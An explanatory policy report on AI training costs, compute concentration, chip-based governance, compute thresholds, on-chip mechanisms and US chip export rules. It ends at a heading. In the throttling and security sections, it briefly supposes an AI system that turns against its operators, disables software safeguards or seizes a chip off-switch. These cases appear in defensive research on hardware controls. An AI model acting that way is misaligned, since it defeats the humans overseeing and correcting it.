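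The developer still owns the chips after the run, so their purchase price overstates what the model cost. Cottier and colleagues count only the value that the hardware loses during training. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value a year, or 8% in 90 days, as newer ones offer more performance per dollar. They also find that chips make up on average 44% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, and servers, networking and electricity make up the rest. By that ratio, the H100 run would cost about $150 million. Renting the chips for the 70 million chip-hours the run takes would cost a similar amount, $165 million at SemiAnalysis' March 2026 price.

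Who can enter the field depends more on the purchase price of the hardware than on the cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost they assign to the training run. A newcomer has to raise a similar sum or find a cloud company willing to rent it tens of thousands of chips at once. It also has to pay for experiments and failed attempts, which bring the total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost.

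Electricity is a small part of the cost. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the 32,500 H100s at their rated power for 90 days costs about $4 million, not counting electricity for cooling and the rest of the servers. The grid connection limits how many chips a developer can run. Both kinds of chip in the table use about 27 watts per $1,000 of purchase price, which fits Epoch AI's finding that power per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. A developer who spends the savings from Blackwell on more Blackwell chips will therefore need about as much power as before.

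The leaders now have more than enough computing power for runs of this size. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the same 40%, it could finish the run in two days.

### Access and performance

Cheaper computing could spread frontier AI or help the leaders to pull further ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that it does both. They describe a model's performance *p* as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns an investment *i* into a number of operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

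$$p=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a new model. Hardware performance per dollar then improves by 49% a year, and better software cuts the operations needed to a third each year. Together, these divide the cost of matching the model by about 4.5 each year, so a rival could do it for about $220 million after one year and $50 million after two. But if the first developer spends another $1 billion after one year, it gets 4.5 times as much effective computing as before. If it spends $3.5 billion instead, it gets almost 16 times as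 much.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that everyone else gets them later. This simple version of their argument assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and software, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. When they relax all three assumptions later in the paper, rising budgets and secret algorithms favour the leaders, while the release of finished models helps everyone else.

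They also point out that the leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has an upper limit. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget can hardly improve on that. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts that models trained with modest resources will approach the best ones, because each additional dollar of computing improves performance less.

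The mathematics behind this prediction is sound. Suppose a model's avoidable error halves with every hundredfold increase in computing power (an invented rate), and the leader always has 100 times as much as the follower. If the follower's error is 0.8, the leader's is 0.4. After both have scaled up 10,000-fold, the errors are 0.2 and 0.1, and the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. Even with unlimited computing power, the leader could not be ahead by more than the follower's remaining avoidable error.

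However, a small difference in error can matter a lot. Pilz and colleagues give the example of trading, where a slightly better system can take most of the profit. Some abilities also appear only once a model passes a certain level of performance, so two models with similar errors can have different abilities.

### Cheaper training through better software

How fast the access effect works depends mainly on software. The table shows how long it takes until 1% of the original budget is enough to train an equally good model, if hardware improves by 49% a year and software at various rates:

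| Yearly gain from software | Yearly gain from both | Years until 1% of the budget is enough |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.49-fold | 11.5 |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 89-fold | 1.0 |

All three software rates come from published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares several estimates near the low end, including an earlier one from Epoch AI that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the rate for running models, rather than training them, at about threefold a year. It divides the fall in the price of using open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) by the improvement in hardware prices. Competition among the companies that run these models should keep prices close to cost.

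The higher estimates come from measuring how quickly later models match earlier ones with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a trend to the models that used the least computing power at each level of capability. Its 60-fold figure is a subjectively weighted average.

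In January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), a combination of many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, about an eleventh of its figure for GPT-5. At the rates in the example above, that would take 1,900 H100s 90 days and cost about $10 million in rental fees. Grok 4 scored 147 with an estimated 86 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5, which suggests that xAI used its chips inefficiently or that the estimate is far too high. Epoch AI labels its figures for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

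Developers behind the frontier may catch up faster than better algorithms alone would allow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the software gain might come from better training data. If some of that data is text generated by stronger models, these developers can move this fast only because others paid for those models first.

New algorithms don't benefit everyone equally, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gain in efficiency up to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Part of this figure rests on extrapolation, but experiments on small language models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) show a similar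 pattern. Innovations that don't depend on scale gave gains equivalent to having up to 3.5 times as much computing power. Scale-dependent ones made the smallest models worse, and this loss disappeared only as the models grew.

A university with a few dozen GPUs may therefore see much less than a threefold gain each year, while a company like Moonshot probably sees most of that gain. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-5.

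### Running a model that someone else trained

Some trained models can run on a single gaming card. Epoch AI compared frontier models up to August 2025 with the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer GPU. The most recent card it considered, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. On average, the open-weight models matched the frontier models' scores 6 to 12 months later. The delay was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies.

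Memory limits which models such a card can run. In 4-bit form, with scale factors, a model needs about 0.54 bytes per weight, so 40 billion weights take up 21.6 gigabytes. An 8,000-token conversation adds about 7 gigabytes and other software about 2, which nearly fills the card's 32 gigabytes. But models that reason at length can produce 20,000 tokens for one answer. A conversation of that length takes about 16 gigabytes by Epoch AI's figures, which leaves room for only about 25 billion weights. Developers of small models are also more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the delay is probably longer in everyday use than on benchmarks.

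With more hardware, people can run larger open-weight models that are closer to the frontier. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the ECI, or six months by a stricter test. From 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months. The gap was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

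Other measurements also suggest that the lag is longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't train for. In hacking and other cyber skills, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These comparisons also leave out some of the leading companies' best models, which haven't been released.

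So far, the lag hasn't started to shrink as the MIT brief predicts. It also hasn't grown much, even though the leaders' training budgets have multiplied, and the most likely reason is that several companies with large training budgets give their models away. If they stopped, users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but new ones would have to come from others who could pay for the training.

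Pilz and colleagues note that a large developer keeps an advantage even when others have an equally good model, because it can run more copies, and run them faster. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve roughly a billion people. Anyone can rent a small part of such capacity by paying for access to a model. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But the company that runs the model can refuse a customer or raise the price, which it can't do once people have the weights.

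### Who has the computing power

Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of the world's AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies had rapidly taken over, and that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in the paper's dataset and China 15%.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use many of their own chips for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much each developer used for its own research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

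| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the running total. If 16 million were running, the other 10 million could in principle have trained 300 models at once, each with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but other companies probably used them for tasks such as recommending posts, generating images and running open-weight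 models.

The leading companies' share of the world's AI computing power is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power increased 17-fold in two years, roughly quadrupling each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a simple example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their combined share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five.

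At that point they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. Cloud companies' capital spending was on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). With chip performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to quadruple the number of H100-equivalents bought each year. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

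If the leaders' budgets stop growing, their models will still improve as chips and software get better. But rivals with constant budgets would benefit from the same improvements and would no longer fall further behind in computing power each year.

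## The argument for governing AI through chips

Frontier developers can't do without huge numbers of chips, and Sastry and colleagues built the best-known argument for compute governance on that dependence. In outline:

1. Developing a frontier AI model takes a very large amount of computing power.
2. That much computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.
3. A handful of companies control the supply chain for the best chips.
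4. Governments can therefore use chips to see who is developing frontier AI, to influence who gets to do so, and to enforce rules.

Sastry and colleagues don't claim that controlling chips would be enough to make AI safe, and they disagree among themselves about which policies would be wise.

### What the premises mean

The claim that frontier AI needs a lot of computing power rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training compute grows. Access to chips has also affected who could keep up. The first groups to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 either had plenty of computing power or had large grants from organisations that did.

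Computing power is detectable if outsiders can find large concentrations of it. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing, and most large data centres mainly house ordinary servers.

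Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are different because anyone can copy them once they are public. For example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Chips are quantifiable in that officials can count them and measure their speed, memory and links to other chips. Their usefulness is harder to measure. A regulator who counts only operations per second would underestimate a chip like the H20-3e, which generates text faster than its low peak speed suggests.

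The supply chain is most concentrated in manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

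| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | high | low | low | medium | low |
| Excludability | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Quantifiability | high | medium | medium | low | low |
| Supply chain concentration | high | low | medium | medium | high |

Sastry and colleagues think that regulating the use of AI isn't enough, partly because finished models are hard to detect. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, and thieves could steal the weights and run them in secret. Training a model is much harder to hide.

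Some of the policies discussed for governing AI through chips are routine, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers. Others are drastic. A public reserve could buy up new chips and release them only when reviewers judged that society was ready. Large training runs could require cryptographic signatures from several parties before starting, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

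### How the premises hold up as hardware changes

Sastry and colleagues concede that the access effect makes training a model of fixed ability a little harder to govern every year. They reply that the most capable models will still need the most computing, so governments can regulate the few companies that build them. This works for dangers that appear first at the frontier, where a delay gives others time to prepare, but not for an ability that stays dangerous after everyone can afford to train a model that has it.

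Some risky models may never need much computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. About 100 H100s could do that many in a month at 40% of their peak speed. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls can't reliably reach models this small.

Custom chips only partly weaken the premise that the supply chain is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%. Its share of the computing power shipped in late 2025 was about 65% when Google's TPUs and other makers' accelerators are included. A regulator who wants a security feature on every chip now has to deal with more designers. But custom chips haven't loosened the bottleneck in manufacturing, because TSMC makes the best chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, with Huawei the main exception.

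Portable software undermines export controls only if customers can get enough chips from a maker the controls don't cover. A customer who can switch from Nvidia to AMD still needs an American export licence for either. Portable software also does not affect how easily officials can count chips or find data centres.

Developers could also split a training run across many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, but the method is improving quickly. The run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations described earlier needs 32,500 H100s, which draw about 41 megawatts with their servers. If the run were split evenly over ten sites, each would draw about 4 megawatts and be much less conspicuous. But the developer would still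 have to obtain 32,500 chips, so sales records and a chip registry would become more useful than satellite images.

The shift of computing from training to inference is a more serious problem. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, and none of that extra computing counts as training. Sastry and colleagues point out that serving many users takes thousands of chips in data centres, where governments can find them and cloud companies can cut customers off. That argument applies to mass use, but not to a small group running a stolen or downloaded model.

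Training and inference are also getting harder to tell apart, because training with reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

### Thresholds in training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models get extra scrutiny. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

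A fixed number covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. By the assumptions used earlier, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take 3,250 H100s 90 days and cost about $16.5 million in rental fees, while 10<sup>26</sup> cost $165 million. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the larger run will cost as much as the smaller one does now after:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.49}\approx 5.8\ \text{years}$$

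The largest training runs quickly outgrow a fixed compute threshold. At fivefold growth a year, a threshold set at the compute used in the largest run will be only a tenth of what the largest run uses 17 months later.

A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, because better algorithms let developers achieve more below it. Epoch AI's estimates for the three models compared earlier show how badly training compute can match ability:

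| Model | Training compute | Score on Epoch AI's index | Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 | no | no |
| GPT-5 | about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 | yes | yes |

If these partly speculative estimates are roughly right, only the lowest-scoring of the three is above the American threshold, though their scores are nearly equal.

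Ansari lists four ways to stay under a threshold, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- fine-tuning an existing model with a small amount of extra training
- transferring abilities from a larger model, for example by training on its output
- adding weights to a model after its initial training
- using more computing at inference instead

California's law narrows the first gap by counting later fine-tuning towards the total. Enforcement is still weak because regulators rely on the developers' own figures. Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the US or Britain.

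Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it periodically. The Act lets the European Commission update the number but contains no formula for doing so. The higher threshold would spare smaller developers, but by the estimates above it would also exempt GPT-5.

Other proposals use additional criteria. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sastry and colleagues also mention measuring a model's abilities directly. This comes closest to measuring the actual risk, but it requires a trained model and good tests. Training compute is therefore most defensible as an easy first filter for choosing whose models regulators should test.

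### Mechanisms built into chips

A government can't learn from sales counts where chips go or how they are used afterwards. Several proposals would have the chips themselves report this information or limit their own use. The readiness ratings below are Ansari's, except for throttling. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research.

| Mechanism | What it would show or limit | Readiness | Use on installed chips |
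|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | how far a chip is from known servers | near-term; stronger protection against tampering needs research | possible on the H100 |
| Firmware licence | whether a chip may run at full speed | near-term with existing security features; research needed to withstand a hostile state | possible by an update |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | what work a chip has done or may do | needs research | limited versions only |
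| Adjustable throttling | how fast a chip runs AI models | simulated | no |

**Location verification** measures how quickly a chip responds. A server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* seconds puts an upper limit on the distance:

$$d_{\max}=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because network delays can make a nearby chip look distant. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

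The method locates the key rather than the chip itself, so someone who extracted the key could respond to checks from Singapore while the chip ran in Shanghai. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, and officials would know only that it had stopped responding. And a Chinese company may still be renting, over the internet, a chip that passes every check in Malaysia.

**Firmware licences** would give the owner of a disconnected chip a reason to reconnect it. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the chip. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip needs a signed digital licence, and its performance drops to 1% when the licence expires. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic technique is commercially proven.

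Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Part II* of a report on hardware guarantees why firmware is harder to alter than ordinary software. A chip with Secure Boot runs only code that carries the manufacturer's signature, and rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. Attackers with physical access can sometimes defeat Secure Boot by disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature. An update also protects only the chips that receive it, and the owner of a smuggled chip has a strong reason to refuse it.

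A hardware version would be harder to remove. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to switch off a piece of essential circuitry. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees** (flexHEGs) are more ambitious. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator, inside an enclosure that reveals or reacts to tampering. The processor could count the operations in a training run and certify that the total stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the model. In the stronger designs, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can block work that breaks the rules. The enclosure can permanently disable the accelerator if someone opens it.

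Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add this hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, ending between 2030 and 2034 if it started now. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster but less secure.

The older chips would remain. If the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up about 4% of the total in 2.7 years and 1% in 3.9 years, but they will still be able to train any model they can train today. In *Part III* of the report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore call for an international register of AI chips that lack the mechanism.

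**Adjustable throttling** would slow a chip down instead of switching it off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) tests limits on a GPU's on-chip memory in a simulation of Nvidia's A100. It recommends controlling the size, delay and bandwidth of the cache that all SMs share, and the access rate of each SM's local memory.

The controls affect different kinds of work. Cutting the shared cache to an eighth of its size slowed the matrix multiplications in prompt processing by up to 80%, but hardly affected those in text generation. Increasing the cache's latency eightfold slowed the multiplications in text generation, but hardly affected those in prompt processing. A throttled chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than 60 microseconds on an A100.

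Ma and Forzani's main concern is an AI system that has turned against its operators. Such a system might disable safeguards in software, but it couldn't reach these controls because no software interface exposes them. They leave open how anyone would detect the danger and who would send the signal. An 80% slowdown also gives people only limited time to respond. Five throttled chips do as much work as one normal chip, and a short but harmful answer might arrive only seconds later.

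### Do open drivers get in the way?

An accelerator's driver runs on the host computer, where the owner controls the software. If an open driver, such as AMD's for Linux, contained a licence check, the owner could delete the check and recompile the driver. Closing the source would make this harder but not impossible, since skilled attackers can alter closed programs too.

Open drivers cause no such problem if the check is in signed firmware or in the hardware. An altered driver could block a location request, but it couldn't produce a valid reply without the chip's key, and it couldn't renew an expired licence. All four mechanisms can therefore work with open drivers if their designers put the essential parts below the driver.

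A guarantee processor would conflict with the freedom to replace a chip's firmware. Petrie and Aarne want the processor's code to be open source so that anyone can look for back doors. Owners could suggest changes, but the chip would run only approved versions. Most AMD and Nvidia customers are already in a worse position, because the firmware on their chips is mostly closed.

### Privacy, security and sales

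Monitoring large amounts of computing can expose trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with detailed reports from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies, and that staff moving between the regulator and a company could carry secrets. Collecting less information would partly address this. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total nears the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Location checks need even less information, though the operator of a military data centre may object to revealing which country it is in.

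The security objection is strongest against mechanisms that can disable chips. A criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned AI system that gained control of a remote off-switch could shut down computers in hospitals or banks as well as in AI laboratories. A government could also abuse the switch lawfully, by threatening to turn off another country's chips in an unrelated dispute. Ansari considers this political problem a bigger obstacle to disabling chips remotely than the engineering. Location verification without an off-switch avoids most of the political problem.

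Foreign buyers may also suspect hidden back doors. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. For two blocs that don't trust each other, they suggest putting a guarantee processor from each bloc in every device and locking the device if the processors' outputs differ. They think this might raise the extra cost from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

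Inspectors would also have to examine finished devices. If they took apart one in every thousand, chosen at random, and a manufacturer had slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, the chance of finding at least one would be:

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

With a smaller batch of 100 compromised devices, the chance of detection falls to about 10%, so Aarne and Petrie also want cameras and resident inspectors in the factories.

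The market objection is that customers will avoid chips that report on them. Sastry and colleagues add that cutting a country off strengthens its incentive to build its own supply chain, which would eventually weaken the controls. Supporters of location checks expect them to increase sales. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes their argument that verified chips could go to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that they would be sent on to China. In a letter in June 2026, companies backing the bill rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales. Tracking is a drawback for buyers who can already get unrestricted chips, but it helps those who would otherwise be refused a licence.

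### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling. The Senate version, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would require location verification on exported chips within 180 days. The Commerce Department would also have to assess further measures, such as protection against tampering, within a year of the act becoming law. It could make them compulsory within two years after the assessment.

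The House version gained support after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee a week later, in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The committee's text is looser than the Senate version. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year and requires a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections would qualify, so chips might never have to report their location. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and inspections at short notice would address it.

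The chip industry has given mixed signals about whether location tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring tool that can show which country a customer's chips are in. This tool and the low cost estimate make it hard to accept the association's claim that the requirements may be infeasible, at least for basic checks, although locating an honest customer's chips is easier than catching a smuggler.

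Congress is now considering the act as part of the defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text released on 8 December contains the act and two other bills on chip exports. Both chambers still had to vote on the text. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

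## How export rules measure a chip, and how the thresholds have worked

Whether an exporter needs a US licence to sell an AI chip to China depends mainly on the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has changed the limits or the licensing policy several times since October 2022. Nvidia has twice produced special chips that fell just below a new limit.

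### Total processing performance

Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figures use the same TPP as the export rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the official formula as:

$$\text{TPP}=2\times\text{multiply-and-adds per second (trillions)}\times\text{bits per number}$$

The first two factors make up the usual peak speed, in trillions of operations per second. Only dense speeds count, and if a chip has different values in different number formats, the highest one applies:

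$$\text{H20: } 148\times16\approx 2{,}370$$

$$\text{H100 and H200: } 989\times16\approx 15{,}800$$

$$\text{B300: } 14{,}000\times4=56{,}000$$

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP. (The B300 figure uses the 4-bit speed that Nvidia lists for some of its servers. The 15 petaFLOP/s it lists for others would give 60,000.)

Multiplying by the number of bits cancels out the speed gained from shorter numbers. Without this step, a chip could be above or below a limit depending on which format its maker quoted, and officials would need a separate limit for each format.

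This correction works less well for the newest chips. The B300's 4-bit arithmetic is unusually fast, so its TPP is 56,000 at 4 bits but only 36,000 at 16 bits. By the higher figure, it is 3.5 times as powerful as an H200, but a developer who trains in 16 bits gets only 2.3 times the speed. TPP also excludes memory. Because of its memory, the H20-3e can generate text faster than an H800, which has almost seven times the TPP.

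### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 and the H20 both have 814-square-millimetre dies, so their densities are 19.4 and 2.9. The B300's two dies can't cover more than 1,716 square millimetres, twice the reticle limit, so its density is at least 32.

The bureau added this measure in 2023 to stop customers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" (quoted in Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls*, 2023). If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit of 4,800, and a customer could buy all four to get the same computing power. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the limit of 5.92.

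The density limits apply only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Dividing the H100 into ten smaller chips would put each one below that threshold, but the customer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would be slower and more expensive.

### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

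The rule restricted a chip only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It sold China the A800 and the H800, which have the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and the H100 but slower links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was legal to export even though its TPP was more than three times the limit.

Slower links make it harder to train a large model on many chips, but programmers can partly work around them, for example by having chips calculate while they wait for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained its models on a few thousand H800s and used such optimisations to make up for the reduced bandwidth.

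### October 2023: two bands

A year later the bureau replaced these limits with two bands:

| Band | A chip falls into it if |
|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | its TPP is at least 4,800, or its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | its TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and its density 1.6 to 5.92, or its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density 3.2 to 5.92 |

The upper band starts just below the A100, whose density is 6.04. Rhodium Group explains that exporters need a licence to ship chips in this band to China, and that the bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also created an exception that lets exporters ship some less sensitive chips after notifying the bureau.

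Sources disagree about whether this rule kept the limit on link speed. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security says in reply to a public comment that it is keeping the limit, but the think tank CSET says the bureau removed it. CSET must be right, because the new bands don't mention links. Officials also told reporters that the rule would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily, and it couldn't have covered them if chips with slow links were still exempt.

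Del Sozzo and colleagues list the two bands under a rule from January 2025, but they already appear in a Mondaq legal summary of the October 2023 rule. The name "total processing performance" also dates from 2023. The 2022 rule used "bits × TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), and companies complained that it never defined an operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that this was ambiguous and replaced the measure.

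The rule was broader than the 2022 one in other ways too. It required licences for exports to many countries besides China, and it covered companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever their offices or data centres were. Because link speed no longer mattered, it also restricted some powerful gaming chips, which CSET points out are not needed to train frontier models.

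Nvidia's answer was the H20. Its TPP is about 1% below the 2,400 at which the lower band begins, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would have put it there by the other route. The table compares it with Nvidia's earlier chips for China and the originals:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
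| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

Nvidia slowed the links on the first two chips because the 2022 rule limited link speed. The 2023 rule limited neither link speed nor memory bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 full-speed links and more memory bandwidth than the H100. The H20 is therefore good for generating text, though poor for training.

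The density limit made chips like the H20 more expensive to manufacture. A chip with the H20's TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay below a density of 3.2. Nvidia therefore had to use a die of nearly the maximum size, even though the H20 has less than half the A100's TPP.

### Memory limits, and a rule that nobody enforced

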